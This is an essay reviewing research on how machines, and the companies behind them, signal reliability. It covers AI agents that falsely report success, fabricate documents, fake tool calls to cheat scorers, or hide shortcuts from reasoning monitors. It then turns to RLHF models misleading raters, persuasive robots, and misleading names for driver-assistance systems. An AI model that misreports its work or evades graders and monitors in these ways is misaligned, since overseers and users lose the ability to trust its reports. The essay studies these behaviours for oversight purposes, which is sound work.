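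*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks designed to be impossible. Each task had an obstacle, such as a broken file reader, an irrelevant file, a missing download tool or a document that did not exist. In some tasks, the requested file was unreadable, but a readable file with a similar name was next to it. An honest agent would report the obstacle and could still offer a guess, if it labelled the guess as one.

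When the file reader was broken, Kimi-k2 failed to report the problem in 97.5% of cases. Even GPT-4.1, the best model on this task, failed to report it in 27.5%. When a similar file was available, GLM-4.5 used it without saying so in 90% of cases. Some agents that could not download a document wrote a fake one, saved it under the requested name and answered questions about it.

Guo and colleagues call this deception, but their definition requires only that the report implies more success than the agent achieved. They also found that agents concealed failures more often when given strict output formats. An agent told to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter has little room to mention a broken tool, so part of the problem is how people write the instructions. Asking agents to be honest about failures helped only a little.

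| Study | What the researchers compared with the report | Was the task feasible? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Files in the action record | Yes | 80.4% of incomplete reviews were misleading |
| Advani | Final state of the system | Yes | 36% of failed customer-service conversations ended in false success |
| Guo and colleagues | Obstacles that the agent met | No | 27.5% to 97.5% of cases with a broken file reader went unreported |

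All three percentages leave out runs in which the agent did everything it should have. They describe what an agent tends to report once something has gone wrong, and are much higher than the chance that any given report is false.

### Why AI judges accept a confident ending

Companies often use a second model to judge whether an agent has succeeded. Advani tested five judges on the customer-service conversations, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several sets of instructions. The best combination of judge and instructions distinguished false successes from real ones with an AUROC of 0.64, not much better than guessing.

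Confident endings seem to be a large part of the reason. All the failed conversations should have received high failure scores, but three of the judges scored those with confident endings 0.27 to 0.36 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those in which the agent admitted failure. Removing the final message raised Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, so the ending isn't the only problem. Giving it the full task specification did not raise it further. On the app tasks, which had no closing messages, judges tended to take a long series of actions as evidence of success.

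Advani also trained simple classifiers on patterns of words or actions. On tasks left out of training, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.83 for customer service and 0.95 for the apps. AUROC fell below 0.70 when a classifier was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse.

The paper reports that when each method flagged 10% of cases, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. This comparison exaggerates the classifier's advantage because false successes were much more common in the judge's test cases. The published shares of correct flags, 50% for the classifier and 58% for the judge, imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test cases and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of cases could therefore find only 22% of the false successes. AUROC gives a fairer comparison because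 it doesn't depend on how common false successes are, and the classifier still scores clearly higher on it. Newer judges may do better than the five tested.

### Figures from the developers

Developers now test their own models for false reports. In one test from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a model summarizes a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. According to Digital Applied's (2026) review of the card, Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

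That is a large improvement, but Fable 5 gave misleading reports on 75% of its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. The results probably differ because the failures in Anthropic's test are part of the session that the model has to summarize, while nothing in a file review draws the agent's attention to the files it never opened. A buyer who took 4.6% as Fable 5's general rate of false reporting would trust its reports far too much.

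In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. The system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, reports that the model overestimates how novel minor variations on existing work are (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Both versions also suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If models report more honestly when they suspect a test, low rates of dishonest reporting in a system card may not carry over to ordinary use.

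OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. That category includes more than false reporting, so the result doesn't show that Astra overclaims half as often.

### Apparent success or a habit from easy tasks

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argues that models have learned to make their work look successful. If the grader in training can't easily check the work, a polished report on a half-finished job may score as well as a finished job, and better than an honest account of the gaps. Human raters may also reward such reports, because persuasive answers can mislead them.

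Greenblatt's evidence comes mostly from working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed, and the agent reported that it had kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had converted the program, it said it had not.

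That answer suggests the model had the information available when it wrote the report, which makes forgetting a less likely explanation. Greenblatt suspects the cause is learned habits and motivated reasoning more than deliberate lying. But these are one user's experiences, and he acknowledges that hard, loosely specified projects like these probably make the problem more common.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide experimental evidence that training can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks a grader wants. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other on documents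 saying the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affected behaviour. However, it comes from unreleased versions of one model, and breaking a promise is not the same as giving a false report on a file review.

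Smyth and colleagues also consider goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns the wrong goal because training never distinguished it from the right one. If the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported, "finish the task" and "report that the task is finished" would have earned the same rewards. The model could have learned the second goal without making a false claim in training. The difference would appear only later, when a user asked it to read 519 documents.

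Training records could help decide between these explanations. If false reports often earned high rewards, the model learned to overclaim from the grader's rewards. If training included almost no false reports, misgeneralization is more likely. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, which supports the first explanation.

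Researchers could also adapt Højmark's method. They would teach one copy of a model that graders compare reports with the action record, and teach another copy that graders read only the report. If the first copy overclaimed much less, the model would be adjusting its reports to the grader. If both overclaimed equally often, a fixed habit would be more likely, but that habit could have come from either a poor grader or easy tasks.

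### Rewarding admissions of failure

OpenAI tried to reduce o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues point out that the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training may still have helped, but nobody has tested the same models without it. A model that learns to admit that a task is impossible may not learn to admit that it stopped halfway through a task it could have finished.

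The size of the reward matters, and so does the grader's ability to detect false claims. Suppose a finished task earns 1 point, an admission earns 0.3, and a false claim earns 1 point if the grader believes it and loses 1 if the grader detects it. If the chance of detection is d, a false claim earns on average:

(1 − d) × 1 − d × 1 = 1 − 2d

If the grader detects 20% of false claims, an agent earns 0.6 points on average for making one, twice what it earns for an admission. The developer could raise the reward for admissions above 0.6, but then an agent could get most of the points by stopping early and saying so. If the grader detects half of the false claims, an agent earns nothing on average for making one, and even a small reward makes admission the better choice. This is a strong reason to let the grader see the action record during training.

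### Checking the report against the record

Users and developers can also check reports after training. For a file review, a program could compare the files requested with the files opened and put "41 of 100 files opened" above the agent's report. This doesn't require a second model to interpret the report's wording. For a refund or a booking, the program could check the database for the change, which Advani recommends where mistakes would have serious consequences.

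The record of an agent's work has to be one the agent can't tamper with. Smyth and colleagues cite the evaluation group METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their records, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

Much of an agent's work also has no simple list to check. Greenblatt uses separate AI reviewers for such projects and finds that they help, but persuasive write-ups sometimes fool them. They do better when told to distrust existing descriptions and look for a particular kind of cheating. His experience also suggests that users can simply ask the agent whether it completed every instruction. He finds that the agent typically admits at once that it did not, though some of his agents falsely confirmed that they had gone through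 a required checklist.

### Written reasoning as a signal

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can include plans to skip work or please a grader. A monitor that reads it might catch a problem that the final report hides. But Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so the written reasoning did not reveal every case. Reasoning can also make a false claim more convincing. Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely claimed success in 79% of its failures, the highest rate in Advani's customer-service data, and it often reasoned that an action must have worked without checking whether it had.

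Penalizing a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning can make its shortcuts harder to detect. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement, even though some of the behaviour had only become harder to see. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

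The signal can also weaken from one model to the next. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so an independent record of the agent's actions is more important.

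## Why persuasive signals can beat accurate ones

A designer can build a reliability signal to inform users or to win their acceptance. The same signal can do both when the system is right, because an informed user will accept the output anyway. The two goals conflict when the system is wrong, because an accurate signal would then discourage the user from accepting the output. Makers who judge a product by satisfaction, ratings or continued use may end up with the persuasive signal without meaning to mislead anyone. Software agents' false reports may arise in the same way if graders in training reward work that looks finished.

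### An apologetic robot and a more reliable one

Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016), in *Believing in BERT*, asked 21 people to pick a kitchen assistant from three candidates, all the same humanoid robot running different programs. Each handed the person polystyrene eggs for an imaginary omelette. BERT A was silent and never dropped an egg. BERT B was also silent, but it dropped one and then tried a different way of handing it over. BERT C dropped one too, but it could talk. It asked whether people were ready for each egg, apologized for the drop with a sad face, and said it would try something different.

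| Candidate | People who chose it | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT A: silent, no drops | 6 | 2.57 | 2.23 |
| BERT B: silent, one drop | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| BERT C: talking, one drop | 15 | 2.66 | 2.76 |

Most people preferred BERT C even though its sessions took 50% longer and its speech recognition failed in at least nine of them. People trusted BERT B significantly less than A or C. Their trust in A and C did not differ significantly, although only A made no mistakes.

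BERT C gave people useful information as well as an apology. One participant said its speech stopped them wondering what would happen next, while the silent robots made them nervous about when to hold out a hand. The experiment had no talking robot that never dropped an egg and none that talked without apologizing, so the results don't show how much of BERT C's appeal came from the information and how much from its sad face. The stakes were also low because the eggs were polystyrene. Two of the 15 people who chose BERT C said they might pick a silent candidate for a task at work.

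At the end, BERT C asked people whether it had got the job. One woman said yes, then chose BERT A on the questionnaire. Another participant wrote "emotional blackmail" on a notepad. A company whose product itself asks users how well it did should expect flattering answers.

Stating a limit can also make a system more appealing. In *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016) showed 364 people one of four videos in which a wheeled robot guides a visitor through a building and needs help with the lift. In two of the videos, the robot explained that it couldn't quite reach the buttons and said it was good that the visitor was there. These statements raised liking from 3.24 to 3.77 on a five-point scale and willingness to use the robot from 4.26 to 4.57 on a seven-point scale. They also made it much clearer to viewers when and why the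 robot needed help, but they did not change trust.

Statistically, people were more willing to use the robot because they liked it more, not because its abilities were clearer to them. But the robot that stated its limits also had friendlier lines, including one that introduced it as the visitor's tour guide. People might not have liked it more if it had stated the same limits bluntly. The limit was also harmless, since being unable to press a button is unlikely to make people think less of a robot guide. Having the robot admit that it sometimes leads people to the wrong floor would have been a harder test.

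### Following robots that have just failed

People also follow robots that have obvious faults and no special charm. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) reports the home-robot experiment that Pagliarani and colleagues cite as a case of compliance despite visible errors. Forty people came to a house for lunch with a friend, but the friend was away and the friend's robot received them. For some participants, the robot moved smoothly and did what they selected. For others, it carried out the wrong selection and sometimes drove in the wrong direction. The robot then asked everyone to throw away a pile of unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop and log in with a password it supplied.

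People who had seen the faulty robot rated it as significantly less trustworthy, but they complied about as often as those who hadn't. University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports that 89.4% of participants followed the instructions. That figure matches 143 of the 160 requests but no whole number of the 40 participants, so some people probably refused at least one request. The type of request also mattered, for instance whether its effects were reversible.

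The participants' own explanations make the result harder to interpret. A second paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), reports that 26 of the 40 said they were simply following instructions, and eight mentioned that they were in an experiment. Some thought of the robot as an extension of the researcher. They may have been obeying a university, and they had good reason to think it would not let them ruin a stranger's post.

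*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, describes an experiment on whether people would follow a robot in an apparent emergency. The robot first guided 26 people to a meeting room, and half of them saw it perform poorly on the way. It went into the wrong room and circled there twice, for example, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016). The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When people opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in by, and all 26 followed it.

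The robot was pointing to an exit, so following it wasn't necessarily a mistake. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow the robot after seeing it fail, there would be about a 5% chance that all 13 people would follow it. Small additional tests are more worrying. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. Computerworld reports that two people followed its directions and two others stayed beside it instead of leaving.

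Researchers at Georgia Tech suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations they considered. The participants, mostly students, may have sensed they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the study.

A robot's record matters more in virtual evacuations than in the smoke-filled hallway, perhaps because people at a computer can weigh the evidence calmly. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* describes a virtual evacuation in which 75% of people followed a robot that offered to lead them to an exit. If the robot had made a mistake earlier, 60% still followed it. The share fell to 45% if a crowd was running the other way, and to less than 12% if the robot had also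 made a mistake.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation, with advice from a humanlike robot. People trusted the advice about equally whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. According to UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*, participants' first choices were right about 70% of the time, but this fell to about 50% after they heard the robot's unreliable advice. Nobody told them which choices were correct, so they could not learn that the advice was bad.

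### Raters who take assertiveness for accuracy

A language model can acquire persuasive habits without a designer adding them, because developers train it on people's judgments of its answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what influences such judgments. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by models, and another group marked their errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, much more than factual errors did.

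The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. To estimate the true error rates, they carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. The cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, probably because they were shorter, but crowdworkers thought they contained more. A developer who used those ratings to measure truthfulness would have picked the wrong style.

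Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality. Some of that correlation could be legitimate, since good answers may need less hedging. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. This only suggests that preference training increases assertiveness, because the models differed in many other ways.

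*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence because it compares models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a program learns to predict human ratings, and developers then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. The researchers trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, to argue for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, or to write programs. People then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

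| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Share of judgments that were wrong | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

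Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The figures for accepted wrong answers cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the change. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for. Some faulty programs passed every test the judges wrote.

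The judges had three minutes to read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people a quarter of an hour, so they were reading as a hurried user would. Careful experts would presumably have caught more errors. The reward for programs was also crude, since a program had to pass only the two simplest tests. But the reward agreed with people's judgments (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as people agreed with one another (0.63).

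Nobody in this experiment rewarded deception as such, which made the result hard to detect. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of trouble. The probe had been nearly perfect at identifying a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance in this experiment.

### Warmth, persuasion and factual accuracy

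Developers sometimes train models to be friendly. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training also makes models more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The instructions for making responses warmer called for empathy, reassurance and the tone of a trusted friend, but required every factual detail to stay the same. The loss of reliability therefore doesn't simply come from errors added to the friendly examples.

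A model that is warmer but less accurate is more troubling than one that only sounds warmer. If warmth makes users less inclined to check, as BERT C's manner made people more forgiving, they would check less just when errors became more common. The two findings come from separate studies, though, and an experiment would have to measure both effects in the same system to confirm that they occur together.

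Persuasiveness and accuracy conflict most clearly when persuasion is the goal. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 participants. Additional training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and different instructions raised it by as much as 27%. Both mattered more than personalizing the message or using a larger model. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that the methods that increased persuasiveness also systematically reduced accuracy.

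This doesn't establish that falsehoods persuade better than facts. The persuasive models worked by rapidly producing relevant information, and a model pushed to produce more may run out of accurate information. Participants' political opinions also differ from their trust in a machine. Still, a developer who improved a model's persuasiveness without checking its claims would not have noticed the loss of accuracy.

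### When exaggeration pays

A simple model helps to explain when a company gains from an exaggerated signal. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose an assistant can either state its true chance of being right, p, or sound certain. Sounding certain brings the company a gain G, because the user follows advice they would otherwise have ignored. If the advice is wrong, the user notices with probability d, and the company then loses future trust worth L. Exaggeration pays when:

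G > (1 − p) × d × L

With p = 0.6, G = 1 and L = 5, the right-hand side is 0.4 × 5 × d, or 2d, so exaggeration brings a net gain as long as users notice fewer than half of the errors.

The experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest that training can change d. If we use the judges' rejections as a proxy for users noticing errors, d fell from 59% to 35% in the first row of the table. The company's expected loss would then fall from 1.18 to 0.70, and exaggeration would change from a net loss to a net gain.

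L may also be smaller than it seems. Participants in the experiment by Salem and colleagues noticed the robot's faults, lowered their ratings and complied anyway. If lost trust reduces the company's payoff by only 2 because people keep using the product, the company still gains by exaggerating at p = 0.6, even when they notice every error. In a single encounter, such as an evacuation or a pedestrian meeting a driverless car, there may be hardly any future trust to lose.

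A more reliable system can still have an incentive to exaggerate. At p = 0.9 and L = 5, the expected loss is at most 0.5, so exaggerating still brings a net gain, regardless of what users notice. But a truthful "90%" would already convince most users, so the gain from claiming certainty would probably be smaller too.

The formula leaves out the user's own loss, which affects the company only through d and L. A patient who takes a wrong dose and never learns why may suffer a great deal at no cost to the company. Fines or liability would bring some of that harm into the calculation.

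Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's standard 1982 model, an adviser who knows more than the listener can convey less information the further their interests diverge, because the listener expects a slanted message and discounts it. A chatbot can say "I'm certain" as easily as "I'm not sure". But this discounting requires listeners to know the adviser's incentives and allow for them, and the crowdworkers in the assertiveness experiment did not allow for them enough.

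*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) calculates what a robot can gain from a person who takes its behaviour at face value. In one example, a robot and a person set a table over two turns. Both want plates on the table, but each would prefer the other to carry them. If the person knows that carrying is easy for the robot, the robot brings all four plates and scores 2.4, while the person scores 4. If the person has to infer this from the robot's behaviour, the robot does better by bringing one plate and stopping. A trusting person concludes that carrying must be hard for the robot and brings two more. The robot's score rises to 2.8 and the person's falls to 2, with three plates on the table instead of four.

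Here the misleading signal understates the robot's ability. A person who suspects the robot's motives can still end up carrying plates if they know nothing about such robots. If they have good reason to think carrying is easy for it, the signal doesn't mislead them, and the robot brings all four plates. A trusting person is misled even with that knowledge. A user's experience with a system may therefore protect them only if they also consider what the system, or its maker, stands to gain.

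Experiments with human advisers support the role of detection in the model. In 2013, Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun found that confident advisers lost credibility when people learned the advisers had been wrong, but remained influential when feedback was unavailable or costly. Chatbot users also lose more trust after a confident error than after a hesitant one, but only if they discover the error.

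### Persuasion in the user's interest

Persuasive cues can also correct underreliance. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, rescuers found people still at their desks six hours into the evacuation. Wagner therefore wants evacuation robots to look and act like authority figures. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found in a simulation that a robot's explanations made people more likely to follow it when the crowd was going a different way.

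Whether such influence helps depends on how often the robot is right. Suppose an authoritative manner raises the share of people who follow a robot from 60% to 90%, whether or not its directions are right. Out of every 100 people, 30 more will follow it. If the directions are right 95% of the time, on average 28.5 of those 30 will go the right way and 1.5 the wrong way. If they are right 55% of the time, the figures are 16.5 and 13.5. Wagner's first principle is therefore that evacuation robots must do no harm, and that nobody should deploy them until tests have shown this. It is reasonable to give a robot an authoritative manner only after it has passed those tests.

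An automated system's manners can improve how well people work with it, as well as what they think of it. Hamacher and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Parasuraman and Miller in which good "etiquette" from an automated system improved people's diagnoses enough to make up for its low reliability. In Hamacher and colleagues' own experiment, BERT B and BERT C dropped the same number of eggs, but people trusted B much less. They may have trusted C too much because it apologized, or B too little because it stayed silent. The experiment can't show which, because nobody measured how often the robot would drop eggs over a longer period and compared that with what people expected.

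Admitting a limit is a useful form of persuasion when the limit matters to the task. Visitors learned exactly what to do from the guide robot's remark about the buttons. But the notice about the skin-cancer detector's weaknesses also raised trust in its predictions, and a company could exploit this effect by admitting minor faults and leaving out serious ones.

### Whether humanlike cues deceive

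BERT C's sad face raises an ethical question apart from its effect on reliance, because the robot could not feel sad. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) offers useful terms for this question, although it is about text. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons. Manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways that weaken people's control over their own decisions. Deception is manipulation that creates false beliefs.

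By these definitions, BERT C did some of each. It gave relevant information by asking whether the person was ready for the egg. Its expression worked through sympathy, which does not require a false belief, because people can feel sorry for a cartoon character without thinking it suffers. But one participant felt bad about refusing BERT C the job and thought its face then looked sad, although the program had not changed its expression. The earlier cue seems to have produced this mistaken belief.

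El-Sayed and colleagues describe a common view that manipulation is wrong in itself because it fails to respect a person's autonomy, but that other considerations can outweigh the wrong. It is easy to defend an evacuation robot that frightens people out of a burning building, but much harder to defend a shopping assistant that looks hurt when a customer says no. The researchers also concede that rational and manipulative elements are hard to separate in practice.

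*Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics* (Carli and Najjar, 2021) responds to a more radical objection from some philosophers, who hold that nobody should trust a robot because trust assumes goodwill and responsibility, and a robot has neither. On this view, people can at most trust the experts who built it. One of Salem's participants reasoned similarly, assuming that someone had programmed the robot to do the right thing. Carli and Najjar reply that people attribute human qualities to objects whether or not they should, and that trust is partly an emotional response that arguments can't prevent.

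That reply explains why banning humanlike cues would not end misplaced trust. It doesn't justify adding more of them, and Carli and Najjar don't claim that it does. They object to designers who try to maximize trust, since raising it for its own sake can be a way of manipulating people. They propose that designers instead look for the minimum level of trust a robot needs to do its job.

The minimum will vary by job, and Carli and Najjar don't say how to measure it. An evacuation robot needs strangers to obey it at once. A home robot that reminds people to take their medicine needs them to follow correct reminders but question a repeated one. Salem and colleagues worry about a malfunctioning robot that reminds a person with dementia several times about the same dose. That person may be unable to question the reminders even if the signal is accurate, and would be safer with a dispenser that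 can't release the dose twice.

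## Names and advertising of driver-assistance systems

A buyer usually hears the name of a car's driver-assistance system long before driving with it. If the name suggests that the car drives itself, the driver has to learn otherwise later from the manual, the dashboard warnings and the car's mistakes. Partly automated cars are the best-documented case of a product being portrayed as more capable than it is, because researchers have tested names and descriptions on drivers, and regulators and courts have ruled on them.

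### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | What the car does | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns the driver or brakes briefly in an emergency | Driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Driver |
| 3 | Drives itself under set conditions | Car, but the driver must take over on request |
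| 4 | Drives itself under set conditions and needs no driver to take over | Car |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere a person could | Car |

The important step is from Level 2 to Level 3, where the car takes over the driver's duty to watch the road. A passenger couldn't see this change, because at either level the car may keep its lane and slow for traffic for an hour without help. Drivers have to learn their duty mostly from words, so a misleading name can do more harm on these systems than on a product whose limits are visible.

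*Autonowashing* (2020), by the human-machine interaction researcher Liza Dixon, takes its title from a term she coined for misleading claims about how much human supervision a system needs. She modelled it on greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how much they do for the environment. By this definition, a carmaker can autonowash without overstating how well its car steers. For example, an advertisement could truthfully show a car handling a whole motorway trip but still mislead viewers by omitting that someone has to watch the road throughout.

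Tesla is the usual example but not the only one. TNW's *Autonowashing and the dangers of putting too much trust in 'self-driving' cars* (2020), based on an interview with Dixon, describes a 2016 Mercedes-Benz campaign that asked whether the world was ready for a vehicle that can drive itself, although the E-Class it advertised could not. Mercedes fought the complaints at first and then withdrew the campaign. Dixon thinks the SAE levels don't help buyers much, because engineers wrote them for one another and nobody can understand them at a glance. She wants carmakers to use the same plain terms for what their systems do.

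### What drivers infer from names and descriptions

In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems then on sale. The survey gave drivers the systems' names but not their makers. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Tesla's Autopilot, compared with 33% or less for each of the other systems, which included BMW's Driving Assistant Plus and Nissan's ProPilot Assist. About 6% thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

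A gap of 15 percentage points is too large to be due to chance in a survey of this size. But Autopilot was also by far the most famous of the five, so some people were probably recalling news stories and videos about Teslas as well as interpreting the name. A modest name can also lead people to expect too little. Cadillac's Super Cruise was designed for hands-free driving on certain highways, yet no more than a third of the drivers surveyed thought it safe to let go of the wheel.

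*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), a study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, used invented names to avoid the influence of famous ones. Researchers recruited 90 drivers around Washington, D.C. who had never used a Level 2 system. Half received training on "AutonoDrive" that emphasized the system's capabilities and convenience. The other half received training on "DriveAssist" that emphasized the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. Both names referred to Super Cruise, and neither version of the training left out important safety information or contained anything false. Participants answered a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher beside them, and then answered many of the same questions.

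The AutonoDrive group was significantly more likely to think that the system would respond to hazards it couldn't detect, such as a construction worker standing in the road. Its members were also more willing to do things like talk on a phone while using the system. While driving, they kept their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals for longer. When the system unexpectedly handed back control, they were more likely to take five seconds or more to respond, and a car travelling at 60 miles per hour covers about 134 metres in five seconds.

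Each group had about 45 people, so for a belief that half of the participants held, the groups would have to differ by roughly 20 percentage points to reach statistical significance. The significant differences were probably not trivial, although small studies tend to overestimate the effects they detect. Time with hands off the wheel is the weakest of these measures because Super Cruise allows it, and the slow responses are more worrying.

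The AAA researchers changed the name and the emphasis together, so their results don't isolate the effect of the name. The insurance institute's survey varied only the names but measured only opinions. Neither study shows that a name causes crashes. The AAA drivers made one trip with a researcher in the passenger seat, and nobody tracked them for the months or years needed to count accidents. Crash reports don't establish a causal link either. TNW notes that Teslas may appear in so many of them partly because Tesla sells more cars with such systems than its competitors do.

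Many of the differences between the groups remained after the drive, and some had grown, which suggests that experience won't quickly correct a first impression. That makes sense for a system that rarely fails, since a trip without problems seems to confirm whatever the driver believed at the start.

### California's ruling on "Autopilot"

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the companies that make and sell cars in the state, so it can punish misleading advertising by stopping sales. According to WardsAuto, the DMV filed its first formal charges against Tesla in July 2022. The DMV's own *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) dates its accusations to November 2023. They concerned marketing that Tesla had published since May 2021, mainly on its website. This marketing used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and said the system was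 designed for short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles then, and the DMV wrote in December 2025 that they still couldn't.

An administrative law judge held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and issued a proposed decision on 20 November. According to MotorBiscuit, the judge reasoned that a reasonable consumer would probably think a car with Full Self-Driving Capability could travel safely without a driver's constant attention, and that this belief was technically and legally wrong. Electrek (2026) quotes a harsher passage that places Tesla's naming in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers". The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days.

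On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the judge's findings that both names were misleading and violated state law, but it reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to address its use of "autopilot". If Tesla did not act, the DMV would suspend its dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the accusations, and it could keep using the new name.

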